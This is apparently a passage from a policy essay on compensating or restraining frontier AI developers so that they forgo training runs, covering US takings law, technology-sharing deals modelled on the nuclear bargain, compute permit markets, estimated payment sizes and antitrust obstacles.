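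The 70 percent rule weakens a developer's claim to compensation. Unlike a closed coal plant, the developer would still have income, and its existing models might keep their value for longer because rivals couldn't easily train better ones. It would lose the profits it expected from its next model, and if it had borrowed heavily to build data centres for training, it might struggle to find enough customers for them. But those losses depend on forecasts, like the distant coal profits that the European Commission doubted Germany needed to cover.

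### Whether US law would require compensation

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts distinguish between seizing property and regulating its use, as two mining cases from the Second World War illustrate.

In 1943 the US government seized a coal mine and ran it to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the owner was owed compensation. In October 1942 the War Production Board had ordered all but the smallest nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that their miners and equipment would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until June 1945, and the government later estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka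 Mining Co.* (1958), however, the Court held that the government owed nothing, because it had neither occupied the mines nor used them.

The gold order is probably the closest precedent for a training ban, since it required companies to stop a profitable activity but let them keep their property. But the Court relied heavily on the restriction being temporary and imposed during a war, and a lower court had ruled for the owners.

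The distinction between seizure and regulation survived in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) explains that the seizure required compensation, whereas a limit on raisin production would not automatically have done so. By the same reasoning, the government would have to pay for a developer's chips if it seized them, but perhaps not if it banned some uses of them. It would also have to pay for company shares, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues in response to Senator Sanders's proposal to seize half the stock of the major AI companies. The article contrasts his plan with restrictions on dangerous uses of AI.

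Regulation can still be a taking if it goes too far, and Musser (2026) sets out the tests in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. A rule that removes all of a property's economic value may automatically count as a taking, though judges disagree about whether this applies to anything except land. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and how closely the government's action resembles a seizure. A developer that can still serve customers has not lost all economic value. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court also refused to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. That precedent would help a government defend a temporary pause more than a permanent ban.

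Developers' expectations are harder to judge. In the 1970s Allied-General Nuclear Services built a plant in South Carolina to separate plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. Regulators suspended licensing in 1977 because President Carter feared that such plants would help spread nuclear weapons. The owners sued for compensation and lost. According to the US Department of Justice's brief in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), the appeals court held that nobody has a right to use property in a way "injurious to the safety of the general public". But the court noted that the owners had built the plant knowing they would need a licence to operate it. US law requires no licence to train an AI model, so developers could claim they had no such warning.

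Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a paper about disclosure rules, that companies investing in a new industry cannot reasonably assume that regulation will never follow. That assumption is especially hard to defend for developers who have publicly warned that their technology might cause a catastrophe.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish a general summary of their training data. xAI argued that this would destroy its trade secrets, which have counted as property under the Takings Clause since 1984. On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, because xAI hadn't shown that such a general summary would reveal any secret. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the ruling left the legal theory open, and xAI appealed. Outside groups were still submitting arguments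 in July 2026, including the Knight Institute, which supported disclosure in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

The case shows that an AI company will use the Takings Clause to fight even a light regulation, and that a court will want specific evidence of what the company would lose. It is little help in predicting how a court would treat a training ban, because a company that stops training can keep its methods secret, while publishing a secret destroys it permanently. The AI Futures Project's publication rule is more vulnerable to such a challenge, since code from a quarter of a company's compute could reveal much more than a data summary, even with an exemption for code that reveals a model's design.

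A government unsure whether the Constitution requires it to compensate developers could pass the limit and let them claim compensation afterwards. Musser recommends this procedure for disclosure laws, because courts are less likely to strike down a whole statute if companies can take their claims to arbitration. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) finds that the First Amendment and administrative law also constrain how the government could license models.

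### Opposition at home and competition abroad

Even if a government is entitled to impose limits without paying, it may fail to pass them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to build shutdown tools and made them liable for catastrophic harm. He later signed a milder law that requires them to disclose how they test for safety. Musser adds that stricter federal regulation appears to have stalled. The economist Wallace Oates, whom Kohn quotes, observed that polluters are far more receptive to help with cleanup costs than to rules that make them bear those costs, and coal owners have shown the same preference.

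Owners may also keep fighting after a limit takes effect. Allies of the gold mines began introducing bills in Congress in 1943, and the Supreme Court ended the dispute over compensation 15 years later. AI companies have far more money to spend on such a campaign. But Amodei has proposed legal speed limits, so the industry may be less united than the mine owners were.

A US law also can't stop a company in China from training. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are four to eight months ahead, but it estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could use that year to make AI safer and harder to steal, and then speed up again if China was about to overtake it.

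A longer halt would require China to stop too. It might do so voluntarily, since its government also has reason to fear unsafe AI. Otherwise, the United States and China would need an agreement. Amodei wants to negotiate one while restricting China's access to chips, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that these aims are in tension. A US law can't resolve that tension, because only China's government can impose limits there, and it would need a reason to do so.

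## The case for trading technology or allowances instead of cash

Two proposals for rewarding restraint don't need an outside fund. Some researchers think a country that leads in AI should offer its rivals technology instead of money in return for limiting their developers. China's government might agree to limit its developers if it got something in return. Other researchers would have governments cap total training and let developers trade the right to train, so that companies that train pay those that refrain.

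### A race between two states

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, use game theory to study a technology race in which discoveries benefit whoever makes them but create risks for everyone. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and begins with the leader some number of discoveries ahead. Each round has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research has some chance of making a discovery, and some chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
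3. Any discovery that advances the frontier might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later round and the loser suffers a loss.
4. If the race continues, the leader can share some of its discoveries with the laggard.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The leader keeps the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has. If it shares the discovery, the two states split the benefit, so the leader gives up part of it.

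Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the terms, both go back to racing permanently.

The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Accidents become rarer, because only the leader tests new discoveries. But the deal removes a competitor without slowing the leader. A government that wanted a pause would have to persuade the leader separately, though a leader with no active rival would have less to lose by waiting.

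### Why cash can fail

If the leader pays the laggard in cash instead, the laggard stops its research but receives no technology, so it falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries. Suppose the laggard starts two discoveries behind and would give up the race unpaid if it were four behind. The leader could safely stop paying once the gap reached four. The laggard expects this, so it would start racing at three behind, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and would stop paying before the gap reached three. This gives the laggard a reason to race when it is only two behind, so the deal never begins.

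A lump sum fails more simply, because the laggard can take the money and resume its research. A court could order a company to repay, but courts have much less power over states, so this objection is far stronger for deals between governments than for a contract with a company.

Sharing technology keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing and the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager argue that sharing technology can therefore work when a promise of money isn't credible.

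In the model, cash can work if discoveries are rare. The laggard can then expect many more payments even if the next discovery would end them, so it may prefer to keep collecting. In some cases only cash works. Technology has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. AI research in 2026 clearly meets the first condition, but forecasters disagree about the second.

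The payer in this model is also a competitor. A public fund would worry about the laggard's training runs no matter who was ahead, so it might keep paying for longer. But it would also want to stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to train even without the payments, and the laggard could foresee that. The fund could reassure the laggard by giving the money to a neutral party in advance. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests a similar arrangement for governments, in which each side deposits something valuable and loses it if it breaks the agreement.

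### How far apart the rivals can be

As the gap between the leader and the laggard grows, the leader becomes less interested in a deal because it would probably win a race anyway, while the laggard becomes more interested because it would probably lose. In one numerical example, the deal holds only when the gap is exactly two discoveries, because a laggard that is one behind prefers to race and a leader that is three or more ahead prefers to stop sharing.

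This narrow range appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a state that is far behind gives up even without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, both states want to make their own discoveries and cannot cooperate, whatever the gap between them.

Raising the stakes of the race can make a deal easier. In the example, a leader that would suffer badly from coming second will share even with a laggard that is fairly far behind. If the loss from coming second is much smaller, the leader refuses to share, however close the laggard is.

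It is hard to say whether the United States and China are in the workable range. Forecasters measure the American lead in months, but in the model the lead is a number of discoveries. The answer also depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by winning.

Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive imperfect monitoring. A laggard that researches in secret can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. If transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious harm, the laggard does better by keeping the deal. In other cases the laggard would cheat, so the leader never offers a deal. If the leader's discoveries are hidden, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule. But after a run of bad luck it may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

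In the model, the leader has no reason to buy off a laggard that wouldn't race, which is attractive to a payer worried about additionality. But this depends on each state knowing the other's position and prospects. In practice, a laggard would want to look more dangerous than it was, much as a forest project gains from an inflated baseline. Justen warns that states might even speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power. That would be worse than exaggeration, because the offer of a deal would have caused some of the development it was meant to prevent.

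### The nuclear bargain

The "IAEA" in Stafford and Trager's title stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. It is central to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Several of them could have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to listen. They revised the text to include new guarantees on peaceful technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment,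 materials and information.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Access to civilian nuclear technology can't be the only reason so few have them, because many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. The scholar Dane Swango argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty wasn't a trade, because the United States hadn't committed itself to helping countries that gave up weapons.

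Civilian help may also have spread the ability to build bombs. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received it were more likely to start weapons programmes, while countries that had joined the treaty were less likely to. These findings are compatible if the technology makes a weapon easier to build and the treaty discourages countries from building one. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to insist that recipients join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Gibbons found that the prospect of getting civilian technology then persuaded some countries to join.

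Even technology that only improves safety can be hard to share. *Keep your enemies safer* finds that states have a mixed record of sharing nuclear safety and security methods. Complex methods depend on practical know-how, which scientists can pass on only by working closely together, and they have to do so without revealing secrets. AI safety methods could be hard to share for the same reason if they depend on details of how a developer trains its models.

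The nuclear powers' promise was also easier to keep because they already had the bomb when they offered the bargain. A leader in AI would have to keep sharing its technology while it was still competing.

### What a leader could offer

Several proposals adapt the nuclear bargain to AI. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies form a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and preventing non-members from obtaining dangerous systems. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the burden of regulation. They could include subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, and cash. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

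*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would apply a similar condition to companies, which could accumulate the newest chips only if they submitted to oversight. A developer would then give up some freedom to train in exchange for the chips it needs for training.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the profits. They think sharing any of these could make a country less inclined to race, because it would lose less by coming second. But they warn that sharing some technologies could narrow the gap between countries and lead one that is behind to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

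The options differ in how much they would help a recipient that changed its mind:

| What the leader offers | Can the leader take it back? | Does it help the recipient train its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments | Yes, if the recipient can buy chips and hire staff |
| Use of a model on the leader's servers | Yes, at any time | Somewhat, since the recipient can learn from the model's answers |
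| Chips | Rarely, once it has delivered them | Yes |
| Model weights and training methods | No | Yes, a great deal |

The leader would prefer to offer access to an AI system on its own servers, but in Stafford and Trager's model this has the same weakness as cash. The laggard learns little about how to build such a system, so it falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to keep it satisfied. The leader has reason to keep its promises only while the laggard is able to race, but that ability also makes sharing technology dangerous.

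Stafford and Trager's deal limits the danger by giving the laggard only older discoveries, one for each new discovery the leader makes. Real research is hard to divide into single discoveries, but the leader could share everything it had discovered before a certain date. If the deal later collapsed, the laggard would resume from a higher level than when it stopped. The harm would depend on how far the laggard would have got by itself, and a payer has to answer the same question about a developer it pays not to train. O'Keefe adds that a country might break the agreement and keep any chips or model weights it had received, so he wants benefits that are useful to recipients but do little damage if they defect.

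Recipients also have reasons to be wary. Dennis and colleagues point out that a leading country could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. It could also wait until another country's public services depended on its AI and then threaten to cut off access. China is particularly hard to fit into such a plan. O'Keefe leaves open whether it should be a member, and the offer would be weaker if China's effort to build its own chip industry succeeded.

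Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade a country to give up an advanced AI programme. The United States might have to share power, for example by giving other governments a veto over some decisions about its most advanced models. He also suggests that China halt parts of its programme step by step without dismantling them, so that it could restart them if the United States broke its word. But if China believed that advanced AI would soon let the United States break any promise with few consequences, even these measures might not reassure it.

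Two companies could make the same trade, with one giving up training in return for the other's older models. But if they are direct competitors, an agreement not to develop rival products could break competition law unless the government has approved it.

### Selling the right to train

Tradable allowances would let rivals pay each other under rules that a government sets. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute that developers can use for them. Each developer would need allowances for these runs and could trade allowances with other developers. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

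In a hypothetical example, three developers plan to use a total of 16 units of compute next year. The regulator doesn't know their individual plans. It issues 12 permits, each allowing one unit, and gives each developer four.

| Developer | Planned training | Permits given, cap of 12 | Training after trade | Permits given, cap of 18 | Training after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
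| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 16 |

Under the cap of 12, A buys two permits from C. C never meant to use one of them, so it gets paid for two units of training but gives up only one. That would be a bad bargain for a fund paying C to hold back, but it doesn't matter to the regulator, because the total is four units below what the developers had planned, whatever C claims about its intentions. The prospect of compensation can increase the amount of training when a fund pays companies to wait, but not under the cap, because a new developer would also have to find permits within the total.

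A drawback of trading is that it can raise total use. If each developer had a fixed limit of four units, C would still use only three and the total would be 11. With trading, C sells its spare permit to A, which uses it, and the total rises to 12. The regulator could offset this by issuing fewer permits, if it had some idea of how many would go unused without trading.

The cap of 18 is too generous to reduce training. A needs two more permits, while B and C have four to spare, so the price falls towards zero. A might still pay something for its two permits, but every company trains exactly as planned. The additionality problem has returned, now for the industry as a whole. The regulator no longer has to guess each company's plans, but it has to set the cap below their total, and every company has a reason to overstate its needs.

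According to Christoph, the European Union issued too many permits when it launched its carbon market in 2005, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent, though that figure doesn't show how much of the fall the market caused. A cap on AI training might start to limit developers sooner, because their plans grow so quickly. But if developers could save unused permits, issuing too many in the first year would also loosen the limits in later years.

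### Who gets the permits

If the regulator auctioned the permits, developers would pay the government and receive no compensation. Giving permits away would let developers that train less earn money by selling theirs to those that train more. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme of this kind for AI, but it covers only running models for customers. Bornstein and Bedi left out training because they thought a cap on all AI computing would be unrealistic and would harm research. Their scheme is meant to save energy and help smaller companies, but its mathematics is also relevant to a market in training permits.

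In their model, a company gets better results from using more compute, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. It chooses the amount that balances this benefit against the cost:

> compute used = (k ÷ (running cost + permit price))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

The constant k measures how quickly results improve with compute. If k and the running cost are both 1 and permits are free, the company uses one unit. If permits cost 3, it uses half a unit. The number of permits the company received doesn't appear in the formula, because using a permit means giving up the chance to sell it. As with Coase's cattle, the initial allocation determines who pays whom but not how much compute each company uses. The model takes the permit price as given, but in a market with too many permits the price would be close to zero, and the company would use as much compute as before.

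The rule for handing out permits could also undermine the cap. Bornstein and Bedi would base each company's allowance on three numbers:

> allowance = current output × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor

Output here means the amount of computing a company does, and the benchmark is the electricity that each operation should need. A company that uses half as much electricity as the benchmark can sell half its allowance. This rewards efficiency, but a company that does more computing also gets a larger allowance. If a regulator used the same rule for training, developers could earn extra permits by training more, so the total would grow. To hold the total down, the regulator would have to fix the number of permits first and then divide them in a way that developers couldn't influence, for example according to how much they had trained before anyone proposed the scheme. Using past training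 would favour established companies.

### Why compute is harder to trade than carbon

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof objects that units of compute, unlike tons of carbon, aren't equally harmful. An operation used in a frontier developer's research may be far more dangerous than one used by a start-up. Trading could increase the danger by moving permits to the developers that value them most, which are likely to have the most capable models.

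Christoph would deal with this by weighting permits for risk. A developer with weak safeguards might need two permits for each unit of compute and a more careful developer only one, so every developer would save money by becoming safer. But evaluators would have to judge the danger of a model that didn't yet exist, and a government could set the permit weightings to favour some companies. The AI Futures Project sees protection against such abuse as an advantage of simple compute rules that apply equally to every frontier company.

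The market would also have to cover research compute, not just final training runs. According to felipecalerof, final runs account for only about 10 percent of the compute AI companies use for research and development. A developer could respond to a cap on those runs by using more compute to look for better methods, so felipecalerof would cap all research compute, tax it progressively below the cap, and limit individual training runs as a backstop. He thinks the limits should rise gradually, because a short pause is likely to end in a burst of faster progress.

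Better methods would still let developers get more from each permit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past improvements developers could have discovered under different limits on compute. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The caps that might slow it were 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. To limit capabilities as well as the size of training runs, a regulator might therefore have to issue fewer permits each year while developers lobbied for more.

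## How much a developer would have to be paid, and by whom

In a permit market, trading between developers sets the price of not training. A fund that pays developers cash has to estimate that price itself, or it will negotiate without knowing what they have at stake.

### The least a developer would accept

A profit-seeking developer will sign a contract only if it does at least as well as it would by training. The smallest payment that achieves this is:

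> minimum payment = profit if it trains − profit if it does not + value of the position lost to rivals

The two profits cover the period of the contract. The last term covers the years afterwards, when a developer that has fallen behind may earn less because customers and staff have moved to companies that kept training.

Profit without training includes whatever the developer can earn or save with the compute that the run would have used. The more of that compute it can sell to customers, the less the fund has to pay. The cost of chips the developer has already agreed to buy doesn't affect the payment, because the developer owes that money either way.

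The price also depends heavily on what rivals do. In this invented example, each figure is a developer's total future profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rivals train | Rivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains | 100 | 130 |
| Developer waits | 60 | 95 |

If rivals keep training, the developer needs $40 billion to wait. If the contract takes effect only when every developer signs, any refusal means they all keep racing. Each developer then compares the $100 billion it would get from racing with the $95 billion it would get from a shared pause, so it needs only $5 billion to sign. If a shared pause were worth more than $100 billion to each developer, they would all want one without payment.

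The discount disappears if a developer's rivals will stop whether or not it does. The last developer could then earn $130 billion by training alone, compared with $95 billion if it also stopped, so it would have to be paid $35 billion to stop. The fund therefore has to make each contract conditional on the others, even though this lets any one developer hold out for more.

### What the leading developers earn and spend

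Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It still made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI told investors that its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

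Investors expect far larger profits later. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI, its main competitor, was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A contract that endangered those future profits would cost a developer much more than a year of lost sales.

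Compute is the largest expense. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total expenses for 2025 were $9.7 billion, about as much as its compute now costs each quarter. That total included $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

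If a fund took years to raise its money, the price could therefore rise faster than its savings. The $2 billion in the hypothetical contract is more than four times Anthropic's 2023 compute bill, but equals only about 11 days of the company's current revenue.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is well above The Information's earlier estimate of up to $517 billion in agreements over the eleven months to August, cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The commitments don't directly raise the minimum payment, but they mean that skipping a training run saves little cash and that a fall in sales could leave the company struggling to pay its bills. A developer in that position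 might want the fund to guarantee its revenue as well as pay a fixed sum.

Some of the spending is easier to cut. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments. Rijo reports that this compute costs significantly more than compute under Anthropic's long-term contracts. If a pause freed some of its other chips, Anthropic could use them to serve customers and rent less short-term compute. This saving would shrink as cheaper long-term capacity came online.

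### What the freed compute is worth

A contract that forbids only final training runs would leave most research compute in use. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers, though all three estimates are uncertain.

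Anthropic's filing helps convert these shares into dollars. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from it that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If total compute spending is $40 billion a year, that share is about $29 billion. If final training runs took between 10 and 23 percent of that $29 billion, banning them would free roughly $3 billion to $7 billion of compute a year. Banning all capability research would free several times as much.

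Anthropic could probably sell some of this compute immediately, because demand has historically exceeded its capacity, according to its filing. Gan infers that the company prefers using compute for research to selling it, partly to stay ahead of rivals. If rivals paused too, that reason would weaken and selling the compute would become more attractive.

However, the market may not be able to absorb much more compute at current prices. Gan cites estimates suggesting that in the short run, a 10 percent price cut increases the use of language models by only slightly more than 10 percent, so total revenue barely rises. If every developer moved its research compute to serving customers at once, customers would get much cheaper AI, but the developers might earn little extra. Using freed chips to replace expensive rented ones avoids this problem, because the saving doesn't depend on finding new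 customers.

Existing models would also keep their value for longer in a shared pause. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders) argues that models normally lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) says that if all progress stopped, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people and businesses adopted existing models.

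Skipping a generation of models could even improve a developer's short-term finances. According to Epoch AI, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both suggested that each model earns enough to cover its own development costs, and that their companies lose money because they are already paying to develop the next one.

### From $4 billion to $480 billion

The table shows the estimated minimum payment for a developer of Anthropic's size to forgo final training runs for 12 months. The estimates are based on annual revenue of $68 billion, a market value of $1.5 trillion, and $3 billion of freed compute. The percentages are assumptions chosen to show how the price changes, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

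| | All stop, freed compute is useful | All stop, freed compute sits idle | Rivals train, modest setback | Rivals train, severe setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during the year | 7 (10%) | 7 (10%) | 17 (25%) | 34 (50%) |
| Value of freed compute | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Market value lost to rivals | 0 | 0 | 150 (10%) | 450 (30%) |
| Minimum payment | 4 | 7 | 164 | 481 |

The calculation treats each dollar of lost sales as a dollar of lost profit, because the developer has already committed to most of its costs. It also slightly double-counts profits, since the market value already includes those from the contract year.

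The payment depends most on the assumption about market value. Each additional percentage point lost to rivals adds $15 billion, which is more than the entire payment in either case where everyone stops. This loss is hard to predict, as the recent history of the two largest developers shows. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to You and Bye. OpenAI, which had been well ahead, was then at just over $40 billion, although the companies' accounting methods exaggerate the gap. A developer can therefore lose its lead in months. But investors still valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion after Anthropic overtook it, so falling behind need not ruin a company.

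The same history suggests that some developers would want compensation even if everyone stopped. A shared pause starting in January 2026 might have left Anthropic in second place, and Anthropic would have been right to ask for more than OpenAI. Several companies can each expect to overtake the leader, and a fund would have to satisfy all of them even though most of those expectations would be wrong.

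A developer that cares about safety might accept less than the formula implies. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated mission against profit. It postponed its latest pretraining run by at least six weeks without being paid. A year-long pause while competitors trained would be a much larger sacrifice, and the company now has public shareholders who might object.

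### Why small payments can protect forests

Forest programmes often pay modest sums. Costa Rica's national programme paid about $64 per hectare a year in the mid-2000s, and a later experiment in Uganda paid about $28. These amounts can be enough because some owners never planned to clear their land, and much forest land would earn little as farmland. The British government's Stern Review (2006) put the value of all future income from a cleared hectare at between $2 for some pasture and more than $1,000 for soya or oil palm. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $28 a year paid indefinitely is worth $280, which is far more than the income from the poorest pasture and far less than the income from soya or oil palm.

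The owner's circumstances also matter. A small farmer who can't borrow may cut down trees to pay for a medical emergency, and a reliable payment can remove that need. Anthropic doesn't need a fund's money to get through a difficult year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and then raised about $79 billion more by selling shares.

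Oil palm is a better comparison for frontier AI. In 2009 Rhett Butler, Lian Pin Koh and Jaboury Ghazoul calculated that converting a hectare of forest to oil palm would be worth $3,835 to $9,630 to its owner, while selling carbon credits from the standing forest would bring $614 to $994. The credits would cover 6 to 26 percent of what the owner would give up. A $2 billion payment would cover about half of the lowest estimate of what an AI developer would give up, and about 1 percent of the estimate for a modest setback while rivals trained.

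### Governments and charities as payers

If five developers each needed $4 billion to $7 billion for a shared pause, the total would be $20 billion to $35 billion a year. The US government could afford that, since Schneier and Sanders put the research and development spending that Congress oversees at $200 billion. But paying a single developer $164 billion to stop while others continued would consume most of the $200 billion.

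Unlike a charity, a government can also lower the price by threatening to legislate, as Germany did with its coal plants. Suppose a developer thinks that if it refuses the money, there is a 50 percent chance the government will impose the same pause on everyone without compensation. Refusing would then leave it with only half its expected gain from training, so it should accept about half as much money.

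Buying the companies outright would be far more expensive. The $1 trillion Greg Colbourn suggested would no longer buy Anthropic, and Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $2.75 trillion at recent valuations. Schneier and Sanders propose that the US government nationalise both companies if investors abandon them, without generous payouts to executives or shareholders. That would be much cheaper, but abandoned companies would struggle to finance large training runs anyway, so buying them might prevent fewer runs.

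No single government can easily arrange the shared pause that makes payment affordable. The United States could pay its own developers, but Congress would be unlikely to send money to Chinese ones, and China might not let them accept it. A coalition could instead agree that each member would pay or restrain its own developers if the others did the same. This would split the cost among governments and reduce the market value that each developer stood to lose. But if one government refused, the price could rise back to what a developer would need to be paid to stop alone.

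Philanthropy could pay for a small shared pause at most. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest charities in the world, plans to spend about $200 billion over 20 years. That averages $10 billion a year, all of which would be needed to cover one or two developers in the cheapest case. Donations from AI companies' own staff are a newer possible source of money. Rijo reports that Anthropic recorded $2 billion of charges in the third quarter for a programme that matches its employees' donations. But a charity that held Anthropic shares would lose some of its wealth if it paid for a pause that lowered the share price.

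### When a rival pays

Competitors have the strongest commercial reason to pay. If one developer stops, the others can win its customers, so they could fund the payment from their extra profits. However, if the payer kept training, it would gain market share and the public would be little safer. The deal would probably also be illegal.

Courts have considered a similar arrangement in medicine, known as *pay-for-delay*. Solvay, which had a patent on the testosterone gel AndroGel, sued Actavis over its plan to sell a cheaper copy. In a 2006 settlement, Actavis agreed to keep its product off the market until 2015 and to promote AndroGel to doctors, and Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years.

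Such a deal can benefit both companies at the expense of patients. In an example with invented figures, Solvay earns $100 million a year as the only seller. If Actavis enters, competition pushes down the price, and Solvay earns $40 million and Actavis $20 million. Both companies are better off if Solvay pays Actavis between $20 million and $60 million a year to stay out. The lower figure is the minimum payment from the formula for AI developers, and the upper figure is what the delay is worth to the rival, Solvay.

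In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that these payments can violate antitrust law even if the delay ends before the patent does. The Court declined to presume them illegal and told lower courts to weigh their effects. A large payment is suspicious if neither the cost of a lawsuit nor genuine services explain it.

AI developers would have a weaker defence than Solvay, because none of them holds a patent that would let it stop the others from training frontier models. *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) may be a closer precedent. A bar exam course provider paid a national competitor, which agreed to stay out of Georgia, and the provider's course price rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face, without studying its effects in detail.

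A sincere concern for safety might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Antitrust law creates a problem even for a pause without payments. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every developer should stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. It describes four versions, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree on a pause among themselves, give a shared auditor the power to trigger one, or pause because the law requires it. The paper names antitrust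 law as a particular obstacle, and suggests that a third party could avoid some of the difficulty by notifying developers when a model fails, so that competitors don't have to contact each other.

Their pause would also cost developers more than the contract in the table, because it restricts the sale of similar models already in use. They advise developers to plan other uses for the idle compute, which would recover some of the loss.

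Companies have had less official guidance on such agreements since December 2024, when the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and referred companies to statutes and court decisions instead.

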